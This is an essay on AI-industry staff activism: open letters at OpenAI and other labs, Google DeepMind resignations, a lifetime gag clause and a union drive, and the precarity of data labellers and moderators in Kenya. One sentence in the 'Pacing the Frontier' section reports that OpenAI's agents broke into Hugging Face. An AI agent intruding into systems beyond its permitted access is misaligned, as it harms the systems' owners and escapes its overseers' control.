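OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 without clearly explaining why. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, soon offered to let him and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, run a new AI subsidiary. OpenAI staff then warned the board in a letter, quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, that they "may choose to resign" and follow the two men to Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. They said they would do so "imminently" unless the board appointed two new independent directors, reinstated Altman and Brockman, and resigned.

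Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* describes a copy of the letter signed by more than 500 of about 770 employees. By the end of Monday, 747 had signed, or 97 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a member of the board that had dismissed Altman. Altman returned to OpenAI within days.

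It is unclear who most of the other 23 employees were, though Leopold Aschenbrenner has said he refused to sign. Some may have supported the board, but others may have been on holiday or unwilling to threaten resignation at a day's notice.

### Money and pressure

Signing was also in the employees' financial interest. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and Fortune (2023) considered it almost certain to fail without Altman because the investors had not yet paid. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was still going ahead, but on the assumption that he would return. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes an employee who later told Business Insider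 that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake.

Resigning would have been expensive. Wccftech reports that Microsoft had promised to match salaries, but only verbally, and that one employee doubted the company would pay for the equity people lost by leaving. A former employee still in touch with staff called the threat to resign "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked".

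Suppose an employee had $4 million in OpenAI shares, which would become worthless if the company collapsed. If the letter cut the chance of collapse from 50 to 20 per cent, it was worth $1.2 million to her on average. She would get this benefit whether or not she signed, which is normally a reason to let others act (the collective action problem). But signing had almost no downside, while refusing was risky because Altman, if he came back, could learn which few employees had not asked for his return.

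Some employees felt pressured to sign, according to Wccftech. The 97 per cent who signed therefore included people who admired Altman, people who wanted to sell their shares and people who were afraid to be left off the list, and the count doesn't show how many were in each group.

### Pacing the Frontier

The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They thought competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone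 to slow down yet.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on the day of publication, when it had 1,134 names. The percentages below are Andrew Trask's estimates, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and use slightly later counts.

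| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate |
| Others, including Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon | 18 | No estimate |

Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. His figure for Google is also probably too high, because he seems to have divided signatories from all of Google by the staff of Google DeepMind alone.

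Of the 1,134 signatories, 867 gave a name and 267 were listed only as "Anonymous" with their employer. Readers can check many of the names, because people such as Neel Nanda and OpenAI's Dean Ball said publicly that they had signed, but they have to trust the organisers about the anonymous signatories. One OpenAI employee is listed only as "Roon", his online pseudonym. He says he signed with his real name, but the organisers used the pseudonym because they thought it was cooler.

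The list grew to 1,224 names by the next day, and Willison, a programmer and blogger, gives a later total of 1,324, which is 17 per cent more than at launch. Mild wording probably helped. thezvi thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories, whereas people could support "pacing" without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or whether it was time to act. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

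Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race towards superintelligence, welcomed the letter but complained that it was "softpedaling". He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Politicians might have learned more about the signatories' beliefs from a bolder letter with 200 names. But that letter would have been easier to dismiss as the work of a faction, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta might not have signed it.

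### What it cost to sign

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter and the company endorsed it. OpenAI endorsed it too, and Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The two companies employed 76 per cent of the signatories at launch. Once the endorsements were public, these signatories were agreeing with their employers, and a manager would have had to justify punishing them for it.

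Meta's staff took more of a risk. The company's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter, but on the same day Mark Zuckerberg described rival companies' discourse as "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment on the letter and Google did not immediately respond.

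Almost a quarter of the signatories in 2026 hid their names, which is odd if signing carried no risk. Some may have signed before they knew that their employer approved. Others may have worried about online abuse or a future employer. Still, nearly half of the people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 were anonymous (six of 13). The lower share in 2026 fits the idea that signing had become safer, although 13 people are too few to prove it.

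Jacob Coxon signed the 2026 letter, and six weeks later he resigned from Anthropic and called for much stronger measures. Jasmine Wang also signed, and OpenAI dismissed her about nine weeks later. Nothing suggests that her signature contributed to the dismissal, but it didn't protect her. Her co-signatories had agreed with her on one request to the government, which didn't oblige them to defend her in a dispute over confidential information.

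### What the letter changed

The letter's effect on the US government is hard to identify. Congressman Ted Lieu linked it to a proposed "kill switch" bill, but Altman was already discussing the need to pace AI with White House officials. Policymakers had mixed reactions to Amodei's September call for a slowdown, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. The letter may have made it easier for Amodei to publish his appeal, but in June, before the letter existed, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause.

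One of thezvi's readers doubted that the letter would change American policy and argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on the company's own management. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful because they give politicians cover to act.

The letter more clearly changed what AI workers knew about each other. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because he thought it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. A researcher who had worried privately about the speed of progress could now see that hundreds of colleagues and competitors were willing to say they were worried too. Google and OpenAI staff who signed another letter, opposing some military uses of AI, thought the US government was trying to play the companies off against each other, which "only works if none of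 us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

### How one person can decide the outcome

People have good reason to wait for others to sign first. Suppose a company would dismiss ten of a letter's signatories, chosen at random. If ten people sign, all ten lose their jobs, but if 1,000 sign, each has a 1 per cent chance of dismissal. Companies don't actually choose at random, and the organisers are at greater risk than the thousandth person to sign.

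In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of this kind of waiting. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will join. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the model also fits letters. Someone with a threshold of 0 will sign alone, and someone with a threshold of 40 will sign once 40 others have.

If 100 employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 signs first. That signature is enough for the person with threshold 1, their two signatures are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually everyone signs. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would sign but nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two signatures.

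In general, let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. Once n people have signed, the total rises to F(n), and the letter stops growing when F(n) = n. In the first group F(1) is 2, so the letter keeps growing. In the second F(1) is 1, so it stops. The two groups of 100 differ in only one person, but an outsider might conclude that the first workforce was furious and the second content.

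The organisers can still make the second letter succeed by keeping all names secret until three people have signed. Anyone with a threshold of 2 or less can then sign safely, because their name will appear alongside at least two others. The person with threshold 0 and the two with threshold 2 sign, which makes three. The organisers publish their names, the person with threshold 3 joins, and the rest follow. A quorum of two would fail, because only the person with threshold 0 would sign alongside just one other person.

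An employee with several years' savings can also rescue the letter. She may be willing to sign regardless of what the others do, which lowers her threshold to 0. The letter then starts with two signatures, which is enough for those with threshold 2 to sign, and once again everyone ends up signing.

| 100 employees | Final number of signatures |
|---|---|
| Thresholds of 0, 1, 2 … 99 | 100 |
| The same, but threshold 1 becomes 2 | 1 |
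| Changed group, names secret until three sign | 100 |
| Changed group, one more person willing to sign alone | 100 |

Real letters can be less fragile because people care who has signed as well as how many, so a chief scientist's name may bring in dozens of colleagues. They can also be more fragile. A quorum works only if staff trust the organisers to keep the list from their employer, and OpenAI's leak investigators asked employees to unlock their personal phones. Nobody knows their colleagues' thresholds in advance, so an organiser whose letter attracts one signature can't tell whether it failed because nobody cared or because it was one person short.

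*Pacing the Frontier* avoided the problem of going first because its organisers published more than 1,100 signatures at once, with senior figures at the top. At OpenAI in 2023, the growing number of signatures probably made signing safer, as in the model, but also made refusing more dangerous. A letter can therefore gather almost everyone's signature even if many of the signers wish nobody had started it.

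### Do companies fear losing their staff?

The 2023 letter is the best evidence that AI workers have leverage. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not run a company without employees. Jason Schloetzer, who studies corporate governance, told Fortune (2023) that if having all of OpenAI's talent in one place is tremendously valuable, splitting it up would slow innovation. OpenAI had already lost one important group in December 2020, when Dario and Daniela Amodei left and founded Anthropic, now its main competitor.

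But OpenAI's staff had unusual advantages. Microsoft had offered to hire all of them, so the board could not assume they were bluffing, and investors supported their demands. The staff also wanted their chief executive back, so they were siding with management against the board. Researchers who demanded that OpenAI delay a profitable model would probably not have investors' support, and they might not find one employer willing to hire them all.

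The 2026 letter barely tests the claim, because nobody threatened to resign and the signatories made no demand of their employers. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop". Anthropic and OpenAI may have endorsed the letter to keep their researchers happy, but both also had their own reasons to want a slowdown that applied to their competitors.

Fewer OpenAI employees signed in 2026 than in 2023, although the company had grown much larger. By Trask's count, 350 had signed by the evening of 28 July. Even if OpenAI still had only about 4,000 employees, as it did in 2025, that would be less than 9 per cent. Senior people were overrepresented among the signatories, which gives the signatories more leverage than their numbers alone would, but the company could keep running without most of them.

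OpenAI's dismissal of Wang, Korbak and Balesni shows that a company can value its researchers as a group and still be willing to lose three of them. A letter would test researchers' leverage more clearly if a large share of those at one company used it to oppose their own managers and set a date for resigning.

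## Google staff: military contracts, a lifetime ban on criticism and a union drive

Google's employees have objected to its military work for years. Their protest helped end a Pentagon contract in 2018, but in 2024 Google dismissed staff who protested against a contract with Israel. In 2026 several researchers resigned over a new Pentagon deal, and colleagues in London tried to form a union. The resignations exposed a clause in some UK staff's contracts that banned them from ever criticising Google.

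### Two earlier protests

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it and several resigned, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. That year Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and it let the Maven contract lapse in 2019. The Pentagon continued the programme without Google and has reportedly used it for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

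Google staff protested in 2024 against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Some American staff held sit-ins. Google dismissed 28 protesters, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026).

That May, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, signed a letter asking its leaders to deny military users access to its technology. They made up 5 per cent of the lab's staff, according to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*. Google replied that Nimbus was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Months later, employees said they had received no meaningful response from the lab's leaders.

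The 2018 and 2024 protests differed in size and method as well as outcome. Google could hardly dismiss thousands of people for signing a petition in 2018, but it could replace a few dozen protesters in 2024, and their sit-in gave it a reason to dismiss them other than their opinions.

Current and former employees told Fortune that layoffs across the industry, cost-cutting and heavy spending on AI had also weakened their bargaining power. Refusing military work has become more expensive for the companies too. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, the Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed deals similar to Google's, so a researcher who wants to avoid military work has few large AI companies to move to.

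DeepMind's researchers may still have more leverage than most Google staff. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the lab has not laid anyone off in years and worries about losing people who are hard to replace. Her sources are Liguori and current employees who support the union, so they have a reason to emphasise their own strength.

### Resigning over the Pentagon deal

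In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract says the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions. Google has said it is proud to support national security and remains committed to human oversight of autonomous weapons.

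More than 600 employees signed a letter against the deal. That is far fewer than in 2018, although Google has grown since. The number of signatures does not show whether more people were afraid to sign or fewer objected.

Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, had spent months trying to prevent the Pentagon deal. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he recounts that he began in January by trying only to stop Google selling cloud services to parts of the Department of Homeland Security, after the department's officers had killed at least two people. He persuaded Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to co-sign a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. He also sent Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. By Turner's account, legal experts praised the proposal,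 but Google's policy staff did not address it until the company had signed the deal.

Turner resigned in June. His campaign is a useful test of the argument for staying to have influence, because he can credit it with Dean's signature but could not change the decision he cared about most. He later added in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Dean had also left Google, but that no public information linked this to the Pentagon deal.

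Turner also gave up the chance of a bonus from a competitor. He said people who leave a top AI lab usually get a huge bonus for joining another, but he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. "I'm unemployed right now," he wrote in July, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*. The formula in the first section leaves out this kind of loss, which affects people who object to the whole industry more than those who object to one employer.

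René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on the security of Android phones, announced his departure in May and already had a tenured post at an Austrian university, according to Mint's *Google promised never to build AI weapons*. He called himself a pacifist and said he did not see how he could stay. The university post made it much less risky for him to act on that belief.

Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, left in early October. He told the BBC that Google seemed largely unable to see how the Pentagon was using its AI. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, left on 20 October after three years at the lab. She had used AI to route electricity through power grids and had no part in military work, but she no longer believed that the company's technology would do more good than harm. She wrote in her farewell letter that the job required her to deny who she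 was, and that no job was worth that (quoted in Italian in Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare*, 2026).

Liguori had first learned about Nimbus, a contract she came to oppose, when Google dismissed the American protesters, according to HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. The dismissals may also have frightened some of her colleagues. She considered leaving during her maternity leave, then stayed another year to organise. After Google announced the Pentagon deal, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working. Looking back, she thought petitions had been too weak and that the staff should have gone on strike.

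It is unclear how much unvested equity any of these people gave up. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, so its employees can more easily save money before resigning than OpenAI staff can.

### A ban on criticism for life

In an interview that appeared on 21 October, Liguori told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Kirsch published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. He had complained to Google about it in September, in what he called a formal protected disclosure, and says nothing changed.

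OpenAI had asked people for a similar promise when they left, so Kokotajlo could refuse. Google's staff had made theirs while they worked there, and resigning did not cancel it.

After Liguori's interview, other British employees checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984", a reference to George Orwell's novel. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes the protest using reporting from the *Washington Post*, which reviewed a contract and interviewed two current employees.

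On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had "recently" updated its terms for new employees, so that the ban on disparaging Google now ends when they leave. The change does not apply to existing contracts.

Existing staff also want the clause removed from their contracts, NDTV reports. An amended contract would be more secure than a promise like the executive's. English law gives some protection to a person who relies on such a promise, but a company can often withdraw it for the future by giving notice. By 1 December, according to Steinhorn, Google was looking to amend existing contracts too, though its public statement had mentioned only new ones.

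Going public seems to have worked better than complaining internally. Kirsch saw no result from his internal complaint in September, but Google made its promise nine days after he and Liguori went public. The change for new employees is weaker evidence, because "recently" could mean before the interview.

### What section 43J protects

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term of an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would stop the worker making a protected disclosure. Google's clause therefore cannot lawfully prevent such disclosures, even though it does not mention an exception for them. Section 43J does not void a ban on other criticism.

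A protected disclosure must contain information, not just an opinion. The worker must reasonably believe that making it is in the public interest and that it tends to show a listed kind of wrongdoing, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety. The belief can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong.

The Act makes it fairly easy to report to an employer, a lawyer or the appropriate regulator, but a worker who goes to a newspaper usually has to meet further conditions. They must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, not be acting for personal gain, and show that going to the press was reasonable. Usually they must also have told the employer or regulator first, or have had good reason to fear punishment or the destruction of evidence. The Act relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious wrongdoing.

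If a DeepMind researcher tells a newspaper that she is ashamed of Google's military work, section 43J does not help her, because that is an opinion. She has a much better claim to protection if she reveals tests in which a targeting system regularly mistook civilians for soldiers, and her managers had ignored her report of them. The Act is less likely to cover a complaint that Google broke its 2018 pledge, because Google can probably change its own ethical principles without breaking the law. Much of what Liguori and Kirsch said publicly was a judgement about a contract that may well be lawful.

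This is one reason a clause can silence people even if it is partly void. The researcher has to decide what to say before any judge has ruled on what the law protects. If she writes an essay of ten paragraphs and only three clearly contain protected information, she can pay a lawyer to check the other seven, take the risk of publishing them, or cut them for free without her readers ever knowing what she left out.

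The risk of a lawsuit can also stop her, even if she thinks one is very unlikely. With £20,000 in savings, she could not pay for an £80,000 defence. One current employee doubted that the ban was enforceable and concluded that its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Google may just have copied standard terms into the contract, as companies often do without much thought, but the effect on a worried employee would be the same.

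Staff probably have reasons to keep quiet besides the clause. Liguori said her colleagues feared retaliation and damage to their careers, which could happen without a lawsuit. Google replied that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation, according to *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026).

### The union drive in London

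Some of DeepMind's London staff want a union so they can object together and keep their jobs. Their campaign began in February 2025, when Alphabet dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report.

In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) held a vote among its members at DeepMind, and 98 per cent backed a request for recognition. Only members voted, although several headlines said that DeepMind's staff had voted to unionise. The CWU has not published how many members it has at DeepMind, so the result does not show what share of the staff supports a union.

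Recognition would cover about 1,000 people, or about 1,200 by Steinhorn's more recent count. Muvija M reports in *Google refuse de reconnaître le syndicat britannique mais propose des négociations* that Google has about 7,000 employees in Britain. The union would therefore represent roughly one in six or seven of them.

The staff behind the campaign want Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries and to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on projects they find immoral.

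A British union can ask an employer to recognise it voluntarily. If the employer refuses, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order a ballot and make recognition compulsory.

| Stage | What the procedure requires | What happened at DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The employer has 10 working days to reply | In May the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked for joint recognition. Google refused but offered talks |
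| Talks | 20 working days, or longer if both sides agree | The two sides held a series of meetings without reaching agreement |
| Application | The committee checks whether the unions have enough support for a ballot | The unions applied on 12 November |
| Ballot | The unions win if more people vote yes than no | On 1 December staff expected a vote soon |

Since the law changed in April 2026, a union has needed only a majority of the votes cast to win. Previously, it also needed yes votes from at least 40 per cent of everyone it would represent, which would have been 480 people in a group of 1,200. Now, if only 500 of those people vote, 251 yes votes are enough. The organisers still hope that more than half of the staff will vote, because management could easily dismiss the demands of a union that only a fifth of the staff had supported.

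John Chadfield of the CWU says Google's managers treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google says it acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of a union. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company has also agreed to let the union Prospect recruit at its British offices, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. Prospect is not one of the unions that applied to represent DeepMind's staff.

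Even if the unions win the ballot, Google may not have to negotiate over military contracts. The unions' formal request covers pay, hours and holidays and is understood to exclude business strategy, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. Google could agree to discuss more, but DeepMind's managers argue that bargaining should be limited to the subjects in the request. Of the campaign's demands, the right to refuse projects is probably the easiest to present as a matter of working conditions. For the others, a union would have to rely on publicity and on Google's wish to keep its researchers. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) suggests that a union might also make Google less willing to invest in Britain, which would weaken union members' position.

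### What a union adds to a letter

A union, unlike a letter, has paid officials, lawyers and money from subscriptions. British workers can bring a union official to a disciplinary hearing even if the employer does not recognise the union. Someone in a dispute like the one at OpenAI would then have a witness and an adviser in the room. The union may also pay for a lawyer, who could tell the researcher which of her ten paragraphs the law protects. Such legal help reduces the financial risk of speaking out for people with few savings.

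A union can also organise a strike, which is far cheaper for its members than resigning. The invented researcher in the first section loses $2.2 million if she resigns. A two-week strike would cost her about $11,500 in pay, and she would keep her unvested shares as long as she kept her job. Strike pay of $100 a day, for example, would give her back only $1,000, though a lower-paid colleague might need that money for rent.

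The law protects strikers from dismissal only if the union has held a proper ballot and the dispute is mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work. A strike purely against Google's contract with the Pentagon might not qualify. Staff have also discussed a "research strike", in which they would refuse to improve products such as Gemini, Google's AI model. Without a ballot, they could lose their jobs and might not be entitled to strike pay.

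Liguori believes AI companies cannot withstand strikes because their systems need constant maintenance. This may overstate what the London staff could do alone. DeepMind had about 4,000 employees in 2024, judging by the share who signed that year's letter, so 1,200 people would be less than a third of the workforce. Their absence would probably delay the next version of Gemini but not shut down the current one.

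Olson found that skilled workers usually unionise before less skilled ones, but software workers are an exception. Only 3.7 per cent of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10 per cent of other workers. Steinhorn attributes this partly to high pay and stock options.

A union cannot replace the unvested shares an employee loses if she resigns, or make another company hire her. It could save her more money by winning the right to refuse a project, since she could then object and keep her salary and equity. But that right would not have kept Liguori at DeepMind, because she already worked on power grids and objected to the rest of the company.

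## Data labellers and content moderators

The union at DeepMind would represent about 1,200 Google employees. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) cites an organiser's estimate that as many as 12,000 other people train and check Google's AI for seven to ten outside contractors. Such workers label training data, rate chatbots' answers or, as content moderators, remove violent and illegal posts from social networks. They have the least financial security of anyone in the industry, yet some have sued, talked to newspapers and formed unions. Many of those who did lost their jobs. The best-known lawsuit, which a Facebook moderator in Kenya began in 2022, still has no final judgment.

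### From the AI company to the worker

AI companies usually buy data labelling and content moderation from contractors. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites the Dutch research centre SOMO, which counted almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI. Together, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 of them.

Some contractors employ their workers, such as Sama, which has its headquarters in San Francisco and a large office in Nairobi. Others, such as Scale AI's Outlier, run online platforms that treat workers as self-employed and pay them by the task. Contractors may also hire through staffing agencies. At GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates answers for Google, agency workers earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues.

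The AI company may still closely control the work of a contractor's employees. "Grace", a Sama employee who spoke to Arends under a false name, worked on Meta's software, which recorded her productivity and bathroom breaks. When Sama laid her off in April 2026, Meta said Sama was the employer, and Sama said it was following Kenyan law. A worker in her position has to complain to the contractor, which may have no power over the deadlines, the software or the price the AI company pays.

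### Why complaining is risky

A contracting firm can get rid of a critic on a short contract by letting the contract expire, or by ending it early and giving a reason that nobody can check. Andrew Lauzon, who trained Google's Gemini chatbot for GlobalLogic, learned by email in August 2025 that his contract was over. When he asked why, the company cited a "ramp-down" of the project, according to IANS's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors*, which relays a WIRED report.

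When workers are paid by the task, a contractor can punish one for complaining by sending them fewer tasks. The worker may never know that this was a punishment, because tasks run short anyway. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers, found that 66 per cent spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks. Only 30 per cent said they were paid for that time.

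Platforms can also deactivate a worker's account, which stops the work at once. Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, lost an account because of an AI tool, and Karen (2026), in *AISW #105*, describes the appeal process as a facade. An employee facing dismissal can at least ask to meet a manager.

Confidentiality agreements add a legal risk. Workers can't easily describe a disturbing task without revealing something about a client's product, and someone with a month's savings can't pay a lawyer to explain what the agreement covers. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that many speakers at a recruiting event held by the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi in February 2026 did not give their full names.

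### Wages and a real runway

An Associated Press report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre puts the Kenyan moderators' pay at 60,000 shillings a month. The table compares this with Grace's pay and American wages.

| Workers | Reported pay | Pay per month |
|---|---|---|
| Grace, data worker at Sama, Nairobi | 30,000 shillings a month | $230 |
| Facebook moderators at Sama, Nairobi | 60,000 shillings a month | $414 |
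| US data workers in the union survey | $15 an hour for 29 hours a week | $1,885 |
| GlobalLogic generalist raters, US | From $16 an hour | $2,770 at 40 hours a week |
| GlobalLogic "super raters", US | From $20 an hour | $3,470 at 40 hours a week |

Sama has said that it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support, according to the Associated Press's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Both this claim and the workers' complaint can be true, because a wage well above the legal minimum can still leave nothing to save. In the American survey, 86 per cent of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and 25 per cent relied on public assistance. A union helped run that survey, and unhappy workers may have been more likely to answer it.

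Grace earned even less than the invented labeller in the first section. Arends reports that her pay was below subsistence, so basic living in Nairobi must cost more than 30,000 shillings a month. Even if Grace had saved a full month's pay, her runway would have been less than one month.

Redundancy pay could lengthen it. Section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act entitles redundant workers to at least 15 days' pay for each completed year of service. Grace had been at Sama for over a decade. Ten completed years would bring her 150 days' pay, or about 150,000 shillings ($1,150), and her runway would be:

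150,000 / 30,000 = 5 months.

This is an upper limit, because she earned less than subsistence and tax may reduce the payment. It is also unclear whether she received the money. Sama says it complied with section 40, but Grace says it offered only counselling.

If Grace had resigned in protest, she would have had no right to redundancy pay, and a dismissal for leaking could also have cost her the money. For a long-serving labeller, redundancy pay is a little like a researcher's unvested equity, although it is much smaller and may be most of what she has.

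### The Kenyan moderators against Meta

Daniel Motaung, a South African, moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, he says that he earned about $2.20 an hour reviewing material that included beheadings and child abuse, and that Sama dismissed him for trying to form a union. He sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. Sama called his allegations "disappointing and inaccurate".

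A month later, lawyers for the two companies asked the court to stop him talking to the press (Nothias, 2026, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*). About 80 nonprofits publicly supported him.

In January 2023 Meta decided to close the moderation centre that Sama ran. More than 200 people lost their jobs, and many also lost their work permits, because Sama had recruited moderators from several African countries. More than 180 of them sued in March, saying they had lost their jobs for organising a union and that Majorel, the contractor that took over the work, would not hire them. CorpWatch's *Kenyan Court Orders Facebook Moderation Contractor to Pay Its Workers Back Wages* describes a sit-in by over 80 moderators at Sama's headquarters in late April over unpaid wages. A few days later, more than 150 moderators voted to form a union.

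The moderators did well in court at first. In June 2023 a judge ruled that Facebook was their "true employer". *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023), by Foxglove, a British nonprofit that supports the lawsuit, calls this probably the first ruling of its kind in the world. The judge also issued temporary orders that the moderators' pay continue and that Facebook provide them with medical and psychological care.

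If the companies had followed these orders, the moderators would have had an income while their case continued. The moderators asked the court to hold Meta in contempt over unpaid wages, but in December 2023 a judge found that Meta had not breached the order "deliberately and contemptuously", according to Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023). Settlement talks had collapsed in October. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could face trial in Kenya but rejected the order to keep paying salaries, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*.

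The case has moved slowly since then. The labour court postponed its rulings in February 2026, and in April it ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to appear for cross-examination. allAfrica's *Kenya* reports this as a ruling in the moderators' favour, but the order was procedural and did not decide their claims. The case was back before the court on 19 October, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). That was 53 months after Motaung filed his suit, more than ten times as long as Grace's redundancy pay could last.

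One moderator told allAfrica that the group was receiving no mental health care and that most people were getting worse. The longer such a case lasts, the more pressure poor claimants face to accept a small settlement or give up. Delay can therefore benefit Meta whether or not the company seeks it. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused Meta of using the settlement talks to buy time.

The amount of money at stake is unclear. The Associated Press says that the moderators want $1.6 billion, but Nothias gives the same figure for a separate lawsuit over Facebook's role in the Ethiopian civil war. In 2026 another 30 former moderators sued for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million, or $920,000 each), according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. A worker known only by a code name accuses Meta and Sama of intimidating staff and dismissing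 those who did not comply.

### The smart-glasses leak

Sama stopped moderating content for Meta but kept labelling data for it, including footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported that Kenyan workers had to watch recordings of people using the toilet and having sex. Grace says that managers began looking for the sources and threatened to "deal with" them. By her account, Meta had emptied the workers' task queues by about midnight on the day of the report.

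Less than two months later Meta ended the contract, and on 16 April Sama told 1,108 people that it would lay them off. They had six days' notice, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026). The headline is misleading because most of the 1,108 had probably never spoken to a journalist.

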